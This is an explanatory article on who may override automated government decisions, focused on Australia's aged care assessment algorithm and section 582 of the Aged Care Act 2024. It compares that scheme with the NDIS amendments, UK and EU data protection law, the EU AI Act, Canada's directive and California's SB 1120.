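# Reserving the override of automated decisions to senior officials

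## What does it mean to reserve an override to senior officials?

Government agencies now let computer programs make many decisions about people that officials used to make one at a time. *A New 'Machinery of Government'?* (Miller, 2023), which Miller wrote as Ombudsman of New South Wales, lists taxation, social services and immigration among the fields where Australia's federal government uses programs to assist or replace human decision-makers. Programs get some cases wrong, so a legislature that permits them has to decide whether a human may replace their decisions, and which human. One answer is a reserved override, which lets only a named office-holder, or officials of a senior grade, replace the program's decision.

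An invented but ordinary case from Australian aged care shows what this means for one person. An 84-year-old woman applies to Support at Home, the federal scheme that pays for care in people's own homes. An assessor interviews her and enters her answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire about her physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. An algorithm then puts her on level 3 of eight, but the assessor thinks she needs level 4. According to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, the levels run from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year, and an error of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars.

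The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include a staff notice from October 2025 that forbids assessors to change an ongoing home support level, for example from 3 to 4. The power to replace the result belongs to the System Governor, who runs the aged care system and is in practice the head of the federal health department. The System Governor can delegate this statutory power, which means formally authorising another official, called a delegate, to exercise it.

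Level 3 is an automated decision because it has legal effect and was produced by a program, with no person making the decision in her case. An automated decision need not involve artificial intelligence. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the IAT as using a rules-based algorithm, and Brown reported in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told parliament the assessment system contains no AI. *AI and Public Law* (Sales 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, uses "automated decision-making" more broadly, to include even software that merely guides an official through the stages of a decision. The narrower definition excludes such software because the official still decides.

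An override uses a legal power to replace an automated decision with a different one. Correcting the data and rerunning the program is not an override. HelloCare (2026) reported in June on a new arrangement under which assessors could correct genuine errors in a finished assessment. If the second run gives a different level, the assessor's manager chooses between the two. This helps the person assessed only if an answer was entered wrongly, because both levels come from the program.

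### Whose decision is it?

A program cannot hold a legal power. Miller explains that Parliament gives a statutory function to a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a statutory corporation, and that nobody can delegate that function to software. Under the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 English case, staff can carry out parts of a function on the office-holder's behalf because no one could do all of it in person. But the principle rests on necessity, so in Miller's view an agency cannot rely on it just because automation would be more efficient.

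Legislatures close this gap by "deeming", or attributing the program's output to an official by statute. Section 582 of Australia's Aged Care Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025, version of 1 November 2025) allows the System Governor to arrange for programs to take certain administrative actions, and treats each action "for all purposes" as the System Governor's own. Legally, the System Governor put the woman on level 3, even if nobody in that office saw her file.

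Deeming gives the decision an author who can answer for it and whose decision can be appealed, but it does not make the decision right. The Act requires the System Governor to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what the System Governor could validly do, but failing to take those steps does not in itself invalidate a decision. Deeming also makes the override slightly odd in form, because a System Governor who moves the woman to level 4 is formally replacing one of the office's own decisions with another. The new decision takes effect from the date of the old one unless the System Governor names a different day.

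### Four choices in every rule

A rule on overrides has to specify who may override a decision, on what grounds, who may start the process, and whether the official must consider a request. Drafters can make these choices separately, but a generous choice on one point can have little effect if the choice on another is strict.

A statute can make a power non-delegable, so that the named office-holder must exercise it in person, or it can allow delegation only to officials of a senior grade. The Aged Care Act, as it stood in November 2025, placed the second kind of restriction on the power to *set up* automation. Within the health department, the System Governor could delegate that power only to senior executives, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) confirms that senior executives made the arrangement covering home support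 levels. The System Governor could also delegate it to the heads of Centrelink (welfare payments), Medicare (public health insurance) and the veterans' affairs department, who could pass it on only to senior executives in their own agencies. The restriction did not mention the power to override. On its face, the text left the System Governor free to delegate that power to less senior staff, after considering whether their posts were senior enough. An agency can therefore reserve an override by choosing not to delegate it.

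The grounds for an override determine which complaints the official can act on. Under section 582, the System Governor must be satisfied that the program's action is "not correct". The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, has recommended broader grounds. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he would let delegates replace a decision that is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The government has preferred a narrower phrase, "extenuating circumstances", for a new route to the System Governor, according to Aged Care Insite.

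Somebody also has to bring the case to the official, and section 582 does not specify who. CareVision reports that under the government's plan, clinical delegates would refer cases to the department. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which speaks for people who use aged care, wants independent advocates included in the process. If only a delegate can refer cases, the woman on level 3 must first persuade the delegate that hers deserves referral.

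Finally, a reserved override may or may not come with a duty to consider requests. Section 582 provides that the System Governor "may" substitute a decision, but it sets no deadline for looking at a request and does not require an answer. This is discretion in the ordinary legal sense, which means room to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances of the case. A statute could require the official to read a request while leaving them free to refuse it.

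### A misapplied rule and a bad rule

The assessor's complaint that level 3 is wrong can mean two different things. One is that the software has misapplied the rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rules award points for each difficulty in daily life and place everyone with 40 points or more on level 4. The woman scores exactly 40, but a programmer has written "more than 40" instead of "40 or more", so the software puts her on level 3. Miller expects such mistakes in turning law into code to remain the most common source of unlawful conduct when agencies automate, because statutory language does not translate easily into instructions for a machine.

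Now suppose that the code follows the rules correctly and she scores 36. She has moderate dementia and poor balance, and she lives alone. Each of these adds points separately, but the total doesn't reflect how unsafe they make her at night in combination. The rules prescribe Level 3 for that score, so any fault is in the rules themselves.

An official who may replace only "incorrect" decisions can correct the programmer's error, but has much less scope to help the woman with 36 points. According to an internal email of October 2025, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing later released, officials must decide levels by the criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe. Her level is correct under those rules, so the override does not apply to it. Section 582 does not define "not correct", and reading it more generously as "not right for this person" would help her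 only if the rules leave some room for judgement, because the replacement would also be a decision about her level and the same rules would govern it.

A ground such as "clinically inappropriate", combined with a power to depart from the rules, would address the bad rule directly, whereas "extenuating circumstances" addresses it only in part. Her combination of troubles might count as unusual. But if the rule underrates dementia in general, she is a typical case, and a power meant for exceptions is poorly suited to her.

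She can't tell the two faults apart, because either way she is told "level 3". Doing so requires the rules and a way to check the program against them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but EconoTimes reports that the Ombudsman thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce assessment results.

### Approval beforehand and appeal afterwards

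Two other safeguards resemble an override but differ from it. One is human approval, which happens before a decision is made. In the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians, software generated a "typical support package" from a person's age, disability and level of function. Officials could modify the package, and a delegate had to sign off the plan, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"* (2023). The software's package was a draft, and the delegate made the decision.

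Requiring an official's approval also doesn't always give the official power to change the result. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessor Application User Guide* (2026) notes that home support assessments have required a delegate's approval since 29 June 2026. Four months later, the Ombudsman was still recommending a law that would let delegates substitute a different result. It seems that a delegate may approve the assessment without having any say over the level.

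An appeal comes afterwards, and the applicant starts it. The woman can ask for merits review, in which another official or a tribunal reconsiders what the right decision is. Under the Act, as published on the Federal Register of Legislation, an internal reviewer who took no part in the decision has 90 days to affirm, vary or replace it. If she hears nothing within 90 days, the Act treats the original decision as affirmed, and she can go on to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The reviewer must hold a post at least as senior as that of the person who made the decision, a test that is awkward to apply when the decision was automated. Judicial review is a further, narrower remedy. Sales writes that a court typically looks at whether the process was fair, whether the decision-maker stayed within the power, and whether the result was within reason, rather than at the merits.

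The System Governor can use the override without waiting for any of this, and the woman keeps her right of appeal under the Act. She must receive notice of a substituted decision within 14 days, and she can ask for that decision to be reconsidered too. But an appeal may not help her if the rule itself is bad, because a reviewer who has to apply the same rules as the program will tend to arrive at the same level.

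### Why reserve the power, and why not

Accountability is one reason to reserve the override to senior officials, on the view that the office responsible for a decision should be the one that can change it. *Automating administrative processes*, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's public guide to the Act, makes the System Governor responsible for the program's decisions. Tom Symondson, head of the industry body Ageing Australia, welcomed the plan to give the System Governor the final say as a return of the "human element" to the process.

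Supporters of the restriction also argue that it makes decisions more consistent. Many organisations conduct the assessments, under contracts that the Australian National Audit Office values at 1.5 billion dollars over five years, and two assessors may judge the same woman differently. Sales makes the general point that when there are very many decisions, no human can check each one against all the earlier ones, but a program can apply one rule to them all. Aged Care Insite quoted an opponent of a Senate bill to restore the assessors' override, who argued that giving frontline assessors broad discretion would put fairness at risk and slow access to care.

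Cost is another reason to reserve the override. The department has pointed out that aged care funding is limited, and every override upwards uses some of it. At the differences between levels given above, moving 10,000 people up one level would cost between 53 million and 200 million dollars a year. Overrides are easier to budget for when only a few officials can make them than when the whole assessment workforce can.

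Critics doubt that senior officials are the right people to hold this power. The assessor has met the woman, while the senior official has only a file. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, wants assessors to be able to correct clinically wrong results themselves and questions whether referral to the department is enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that a Senate committee has also asked for a law that permits human intervention at the point of assessment.

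Another doubt is whether mistakes are rare enough for a handful of senior officials to deal with, which nobody has established. The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were right or measure how often they were wrong. The Hindustan Times article notes that the IAT contains 11 assessment instruments, each with its own error rate, and that these errors compound when the tool combines the instruments.

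People may also struggle to make their case to a distant official. According to the same article, applicants often do not know the scoring that led to their level. The woman on level 3 might therefore have to argue against a calculation she has never seen.

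## How do laws decide who may correct an automated decision?

Australia's Aged Care Act reserves to senior executives only the power to set up automation, so its text does not prevent the assessor who disagreed with the woman's level 3 from holding the power to replace it. Laws in other countries rarely specify how senior the person who corrects a program must be. Several instead require that person to be competent to judge the case.

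### What the aged care program may decide

Section 582 of the *Aged Care Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) lets the System Governor use a program to set classification levels, as in the woman's case, and also to assign priority categories, allocate funded places, decide the order of the queue, work out subsidies and fees, apply the means tests and produce star ratings for care homes. The minister can extend this list by making rules, which are legislative instruments and so come before Parliament. The arrangement that puts a program into use is not a legislative instrument, so Parliament cannot disallow it.

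The System Governor can override everything on the list, including a program's failure to act. If a program drops an application from the queue without deciding it, that failure counts as an "administrative action" under section 582, so the System Governor can find it incorrect and make a decision in its place. The original text only allowed the System Governor to substitute one decision for another. Parliament widened it through the *Aged Care and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), which took effect immediately after the main Act began in November 2025. The same amendments bar the System Governor from backdating a correction to before the day of the program's action.

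The only ground for an override is that the program's action is "not correct". This wording suits some items on the list better than others, and the drafters seem to have had calculations in mind. Anyone with the formula and the inputs can show when a subsidy payment is wrong, but a level of care need is partly a judgement, and two competent clinicians may disagree about it without either having made a mistake.

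The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has automated only some of the classification decisions that the Act lets it automate. According to its public statement, programs set the levels for ongoing home support and ongoing residential care, while an "assessor delegate" makes the other classification decisions. Those delegates act under section 78(1), the same power that the program uses for home support. Under the Act, arranging to automate a decision does not prevent the System Governor from making it without the program. So the department could assign a person to set home support levels from the start, as long as that person followed the prescribed criteria.

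Section 583 requires the System Governor to publish a statement identifying the provisions under which programs act. The department's annual report must also give the total number of substituted actions, their kinds, and the kinds of automated action that proved incorrect. These figures show how often the override was used, but the report need not disclose who used it or how many people requested it unsuccessfully. A low number could therefore mean that the program is accurate or that the override is inaccessible.

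The duties in section 583 do little for a person with a grievance, because a substituted decision remains valid even if the System Governor fails to notify her of it or to explain how to have it reconsidered. Parliament added that protection for the department in 2025. However, according to a note to the section, an automated action may still be invalid even if the System Governor has taken every required step.

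### Who may hold the override

Section 567 covers delegation in and around the health department. It lets the System Governor delegate "all or any" functions and powers under the Act, except a group of regulatory powers, to anyone who works for a federal body, for an organisation that performs services for one, or for a subcontractor. The limit to senior executives applies only to the power to set up the program, in section 582(1), and not to the override, in section 582(4).

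Seniority is a consideration only when the delegate is a public servant. Before the System Governor delegates the override to somebody outside the public service, such as an assessor employed by a contracted organisation, the Act requires the System Governor to consider that person's qualifications or expertise.

The provision on the veterans' affairs department suggests that the omission was deliberate. It lets the System Governor delegate to the head of that department the powers "under section 582", which include both the power to automate and the override. A few lines later, it restricts what the head may delegate to less senior staff, but that restriction refers only to section 582(1). The drafters were evidently considering the whole section when they restricted only one part of it. They wrote this provision in 2025, together with matching limits for Centrelink and Medicare, which also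 refer only to subsection (1).

A court could still find an implied limit, on the argument that the officials who installed a program and must oversee it should be the ones to correct it. The Act's express words make that argument hard to win. Guidance from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing also counts against it. *Delegating responsibilities*, a page of the department's guide to the Act, applies the senior-executive restriction to the power to automate. Another page describes the override as available to "the System Governor or a delegate". The guide is not law, but it would be odd for the department to argue in court for a restriction that its guide leaves out.

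These sections appear to remain in the Act's latest version. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Aged Care Act 2024* (2026) lists a version dated 1 July 2026, with the same headings for delegation and automation. The changes that the 2025 amending Act scheduled for that date mostly adjust references to veterans' legislation and do not amend sections 567, 582 or 583.

The Act also lets the System Governor delegate part of the override, instead of keeping all of it or giving it to the entire assessment workforce. Section 577 allows a delegation to be limited to specified kinds of matters, and section 579 requires delegates to follow the System Governor's directions. The department could, for example, let senior clinicians in the assessment organisations correct levels for people with dementia, and direct them to record their reasons. It would have to word its directions carefully, because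 an instruction to refuse every case of a certain type could breach the rule against fettering.

The ban on changing levels that assessors faced in November 2025 was therefore an administrative choice. HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* reports that the Senate committee called for a law letting health professionals override the algorithm. The System Governor could already give them the existing override by signing a delegation. New legislation would be needed to allow overrides on a wider ground than "not correct", or to give health professionals a power that the department could not take back by revoking the delegation. The woman whose 36 points produce level 3 under a bad rule would need the wider ground, because her result is correct under that rule.

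### Automation reaches the disability scheme

Parliament has since authorised automated decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) as well. It passed the amending bill on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The disability newsletter *The Week that Was* (abilityNEWS, 2026) reports that the Senate made 63 amendments and that the bill became Act 66 of 2026 after royal assent.

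Schedule 3, which covers automation, starts on the seventh day after royal assent, according to the Australian Parliament's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The newsletter dates the record of assent to Thursday, 20 August. If assent fell on that day, the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme, could begin to automate on 27 August.

The bill's proposed section 59B covers more than calculations. It allows a program to exercise discretion, make evaluative judgements and stand in for a state of mind. Statutes often give an official a power only if the official "is satisfied" of something, for instance that a person needs a certain support. A program has no such state of mind, so a legislature that wants to automate the power has to provide that the program's output counts in its place.

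The power to automate could apply widely. When the agency decides whether to fund a support, it has to consider value for money, whether the support is effective and beneficial, and what family and other informal carers contribute, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). Each of these requires an evaluative judgement. The agency might not automate any of these judgements, since it does not have to use the power.

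The more a program's decision depends on judgement, the more it matters who can replace it and why. An official can check a subsidy against the formula, but has no formula for checking a judgement about whether a family can cope. If officials could override a decision only because it was "not correct", they might have to accept any reasonable judgement. The official outline of the bill refers to "protections and requirements on how decisions and processes are to be automated" but doesn't name anyone who may replace a decision. The government's list of the amendments moved in the Senate on 18 August contains nothing on automation.

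One of those Senate amendments does deal with rank, but for banning orders, which stop unsafe providers and workers from delivering NDIS supports. It allows employees at Executive Level 2, the grade just below the senior executives, to make, vary or revoke these orders. The government's reason was to speed up decisions. A banning order can end someone's livelihood, which is a more serious matter than moving one person up a funding level. If speed justifies lowering the grade for banning orders, it is hard to see why the funding decision should need a higher one, unless the real concern is the budget.

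Another amendment is an example of a duty to respond. A participant whose needs have changed in a significant and lasting way can ask for a reassessment of their plan. If the agency has not decided within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused, and the participant can seek a review. A reassessment differs from an override because it deals with changed circumstances. Still, section 582 of the Aged Care Act gives no similar option to somebody whose request for an override goes unanswered. An independent review of the amendments, due to start in October 2027, must consider their effect on review and appeal rights.

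### Human intervention as a right

Data protection law in Britain and the European Union gives people affected by automated decisions a right to human intervention, but leaves the organisation to decide who intervenes.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. They apply to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and that an organisation takes with no meaningful human involvement. If a British council used a program like the IAT to set the woman's care budget, Article 22C would require it to tell her about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. She would not first have to show that the program had made an error.

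Because the program would use health data, Article 22B would let the council automate the decision only with her explicit consent, or for reasons of substantial public interest under a contract or legal authorisation. But the Articles set no grade or qualification for the human who intervenes, and do not specify what that person must be able to change. Article 22D allows the Secretary of State to define meaningful human involvement by regulations, and so to change which decisions count as automated.

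In Australia, home support assessments now need a delegate's approval. Under the British test, this approval would probably not count as meaningful involvement in setting the level of support, because the delegate can apparently only approve the program's result.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, begins with a prohibition, framed as a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express their view, and a way to contest the decision.

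Automated decisions about public benefits usually depend on authorisation by law, where the text of Article 22 is weaker. The authorising law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but the article does not list them. A national parliament could therefore decide who may override a decision much as Australia's did, subject to a court's view of what is suitable. Parliaments can also be stricter. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act is close to the reverse of proposed section 59B, because it allows a fully automated administrative act only where the law permits it and leaves neither discretion nor room for evaluative judgement.

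European regulators have partly specified who should intervene. In its 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, stated that a reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision. The European Court of Justice has also made it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human at the end of the process. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the court held that a company's automated credit score is itself a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, a score that an official almost always follows could count as an automated decision even though the official signs the final decision.

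### Competence, training and authority

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 comes closest to a general standard for the person who corrects an automated decision. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that an overseer can understand their limits, stay alert to the habit of trusting the machine, and disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support those people.

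Articles 14 and 26 require the same person to have both competence and authority, meaning the power to act on what they see. An agency can grant this authority to a junior official. Under the current Australian arrangement, an aged care assessor is trained to judge frailty but has no power over the level, while a departmental head without clinical knowledge would have the authority but lack the competence.

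This standard would be of limited help to somebody in the woman's position. High-risk uses include systems with which public authorities evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, so an AI system that allocated care could qualify. But the Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written entirely by people, so the rules-based IAT would probably fall outside the Act. Article 14 also creates no legal power. It ensures that the overseer can technically reverse an output, but national administrative law still determines whether she may issue a different decision.

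The duties also do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Keeping some decisions away from the program

Canada and California rely less on correction. For the decisions they consider most serious, they require a human to decide in the first place.

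Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has since revised, binds most federal departments. It covers rules-based systems as well as machine learning, so software like the IAT would not be excluded on technical grounds. A department must first rate its system's likely impact on a four-level scale, according to how serious, lasting and reversible the effects are. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

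Like the Aged Care Act, the Canadian directive used seniority to control the system as a whole. The 2019 version required a department to get its deputy head's approval to operate a level III system, and the Treasury Board's approval for level IV. It set no grade for the human who makes the final decision in an individual case. That division makes sense. The department's leadership should decide whether to launch a system, because the launch affects everyone the system will assess and commits the department's money and reputation. An individual case depends on facts that somebody closer to it can judge.

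California's Senate Bill 1120, enacted in 2024 and in force since January 2025, goes furthest in requiring clinical competence. It covers health plans and insurers that use AI, an algorithm or other software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

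Under this rule, the insurer can let software approve a request, because an approval gives the patient what her doctor asked for, but it must pay a professional to decide on any refusal. A government could adapt the idea to aged care by letting the program set a level when the assessor agrees with it and requiring a clinician to decide when the assessor thinks it is too low. This would cost more than a reserved override, since assessors would have a reason to disagree often, but the woman would not have to find and persuade anybody.

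Senate Bill 1120 governs insurers, though, whose reviewers judge a particular treatment under a standard of medical necessity that already allows for individual circumstances. An aged care clinician would need a comparable standard, because without one she would have to work from the same 36 points and table of levels as the program.

### The four choices compared

The table shows, for each law, the four choices that anyone writing a rule on overrides has to make. For Canada and California, "correct" includes making the decision instead of the program.

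| Law | Who may correct | On what ground | Who starts the process | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged Care Act 2024 (Australia) | System Governor or a delegate; no fixed minimum grade | The program's action is "not correct" | Not specified | None for override requests |
| NDIS amendments of 2026 (Australia) | Official outline names nobody | Official outline gives none | For a reassessment: the participant or an authorised person | For a reassessment: 90 days of silence count as refusal and open the way to review |
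| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A human acting for the organisation; grade and qualifications open | No error needs to be shown | The person affected | Yes, the organisation must enable intervention and challenge |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Contract or consent: a human acting for the organisation. Authorisation by law: that law decides | Contract or consent: no error needs to be shown. Authorisation by law: that law decides | The person affected, or as the authorising law provides | Yes for contract or consent; otherwise as the authorising law provides |
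| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers with competence, training and authority | Any output that the overseer judges should not stand | The overseer | Organisation must assign overseers; these Articles give individuals no right to request an override |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | Higher impact levels: a human of unspecified grade | The ordinary merits of the case | Higher levels: nobody needs to ask. Lower levels: existing appeal routes | Higher levels: a human must make the final decision |
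| Senate Bill 1120 (California) | Licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issue | Medical necessity in the individual case | Nobody needs to ask | Yes, before any denial, delay or modification on grounds of medical necessity |

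## What happened when aged care assessors in Australia lost the override?

Until November 2025, Australian aged care assessors could override the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) if they thought its result was wrong. The health department's workforce guide still allowed this in May 2025, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. The department then forbade overrides for ongoing home support in a manual that took effect on 1 November, alongside the new Aged Care Act and the Support at Home program. Providers and assessors told the outlet's sister publication that they had heard about the change only a few days earlier.

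A year later, the Senate had passed a bill to restore the assessors' override, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman and a Senate committee had called for a change in the law. The government preferred to refer difficult cases to the System Governor.

### From an interview to a funding level

An assessment starts with an interview, which can take up to three hours when someone has complex needs. Assessors conduct about 24 per cent of assessments by phone. Officials gave both figures to a Senate inquiry in 2026, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor answers the IAT's questions and, where necessary, uses one or more of its 11 validated scales, which are standard tests that researchers have checked against the condition they are meant to measure. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a bundle of internal emails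 and notices released under freedom of information law, mentions a depression scale, a mobility index and a cognitive test designed for Indigenous Australians.

The algorithm then works in three layers. The first sorts people by functional ability, meaning what they can do for themselves. The second accounts for how well their present help covers their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's situation more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help. The output is one of the eight levels of Support at Home, a place in the separate Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or a finding that the person is ineligible for ongoing home support.

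The points in the example of the 84-year-old woman were a simplification of this. Her combination of dementia, poor balance and living alone would presumably matter most in the third layer, which is also the hardest to inspect. In an email of 19 October 2025, an official explained that the Aged Care Rules spell out the first two layers but not the regression equations that make up the third. In its simplest form, a regression equation gives each factor a weight and adds up the results:

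score = (weight A × factor A) + (weight B × factor B) + …

An equation of this form counts dementia and living alone separately. It accounts for the extra danger of living alone with dementia only if its designers added a term for the combination, and a reader of the Rules can't tell whether they did.

The health department denies that the IAT is machine learning, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Regression is a borderline case, because analysts usually estimate the weights from data. But the department says it reviews and updates the algorithm, which fits a program with fixed equations that does not learn from new cases.

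Nothing the assessor writes in the free-text boxes affects the level. Officials told the Senate that assessors use these notes later, when they write the person's support plan. If the woman's assessor notes that she has twice left the stove on at night, this may influence which services the plan recommends, but not how much funding she gets for them.

It is also uncertain how well the levels match people's needs. According to the Hindustan Times article, the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, see what care they need, and check whether the services they received led to good outcomes. The article found no public evidence that anyone had done this for the IAT. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with given answers would need, and experts can disagree about that.

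A separate algorithm sets each person's priority, which determines how long they wait for funding. Assessors can't change this priority either. Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026) gives the waits at the end of June 2026 as up to a month for urgent cases, five to six months for medium priority and seven to eight months for standard priority. One family complained to the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), a French account of the Ombudsman's report. An override limited to funding levels would not have shortened her wait.

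On 6 October 2026 the department published some of the rules behind the classification algorithm, but neither SocialMag nor EconoTimes mentions a similar release for the priority algorithm. The Ombudsman called the IAT a "technological black box", whereas the official who wrote the email of 19 October 2025 had argued that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it is "not a black box model". Both descriptions can be right, because the equations were always readable to the department's staff but not to anyone outside.

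### A trial that kept the human decision-maker

Assessors could override early versions of the IAT. Development began in 2020, and in 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors tried it on actors playing older people. An official told the Senate inquiry that the override was available in that trial.

A three-month national trial began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were fit for building a classification system. In their review, which is among the released documents, the consultants mainly considered a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly setting funding. They thought it prudent to run any such system for a while before funding depended on it. They also wrote that their scope did not include examining whether the system would perform well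 enough to remove the human decision-maker.

The consultants also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed each of the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression, probably because few people met the criteria for taking them. Assessors also made very little use of the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them of the tests' importance. This left little data on which to base judgements about people whose main problem is dementia. The department may have made up for this later, since EconoTimes reports that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm.

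While preparing the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override, according to testimony from Greg Pugh, who heads the department's home support division. In October 2025, the department drafted an answer for anyone who asked how it could know the algorithm was right without the assessors' clinical judgement. The answer relied on the 22,000 trial assessments, but didn't mention that the consultants who reviewed the trial data had left open whether the system needed a human.

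### What the department told assessors

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing bases its legal case on rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets out the criteria for each level. Just before the new Act took effect, managers phoned the assessment organisations with talking points that the department has since released. According to the talking points, the rule is prescriptive and doesn't allow anyone to recommend or approve an ongoing level that differs from the tool's.

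Ministers make the Aged Care Rules, so the government could remove this obstacle without an Act of Parliament. The argument is also weaker for the third layer than for the other two. If the Rules don't contain the equations, they may not forbid a delegate to depart from the equations' result, though they might forbid it indirectly by tying each level to the tool's output.

The talking points describe the change as based on "clear legal guidance". Less than two weeks earlier, however, staff were still commenting on a list of example scenarios, and one staff member thought a set of draft instructions still ran into "the authority issue". The department withheld much of this exchange as legally privileged, so the advice is not public.

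Assessors could still use the override to recommend restorative care (which helps people regain lost abilities), end-of-life care at home, or transition care after a hospital stay. They could also use it to recommend permanent or short-term residential care, as long as they were not also recommending ongoing home support. These exceptions let assessors replace one kind of care with another, but not give someone more ongoing help at home. The department also ruled out an exception for First Nations people and instead pointed assessors to the culturally appropriate scales in the IAT.

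The software did not enforce the ban. An assessor who overrode a home support level would only see a prompt asking for a reason. The department planned to monitor these overrides from 1 November and to raise any that broke the guidance with the assessment organisations, as part of managing their contracts. It promised to be "supportive and educational" while everyone adjusted. Yet at the Senate hearing, its officials couldn't say how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome. A list of attempted overrides with the assessors' reasons would be among the best available evidence of where the tool goes wrong.

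Pugh defended the change by saying that under the old system of Home Care Packages, people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Roughly 20 to 25 per cent of the packages assessors approved were at level four, the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60 per cent. Differences in health are unlikely to explain a gap that wide, so his concern about consistency is reasonable.

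His other figure, 4 billion dollars in unspent package funds, is weaker evidence that assessors were too generous, because people also leave money unspent when they can't find a provider. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, has blamed providers' limited capacity for a more recent underspend, according to HeadTopics.

### Who decided that the woman is on level 3?

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has given three different accounts of who sets a home support level. In an email of 14 October 2025, two officials settled on the description that assessment delegates make the decision in practice, based on the information in the IAT. But the formal statement that the department published under the Act lists those levels as automated.

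Julia Atkinson, another department official, gave the third account to the Senate inquiry. She said the assessor decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately describe the person, but does not decide the outcome. The delegate then acts as a "check and balance". Senator David Pocock objected that delegates receive a result they cannot change and still count as the decision-maker.

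This matters for the woman on level 3 because the System Governor's override applies only if a program made the decision. If a delegate made it, she would have to ask for a reconsideration. The formal statement is the better guide because the Act requires the department to publish it, whereas an internal email has no legal force. But a delegate who had read only the October email could easily have misinformed her about who had decided her case.

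### Must a reviewer apply the same criteria?

The department told assessors that unhappy clients could ask for a reconsideration within 28 days of receiving the decision notice. Officials told the Senate that 24 of the first 181 completed reviews had changed the decision, though those reviews covered all kinds of decisions by assessment organisations.

A reviewer can probably correct the facts but not change the criteria. If the assessor recorded that the woman walks safely and she does not, a reviewer can change that answer and work out the level again. But a reviewer who replaces a level is making a classification decision, so the reviewer must follow the Rules. The same reasoning applies to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which exercises the powers of the original decision-maker and can't set aside a valid legislative instrument because it produces a harsh result.

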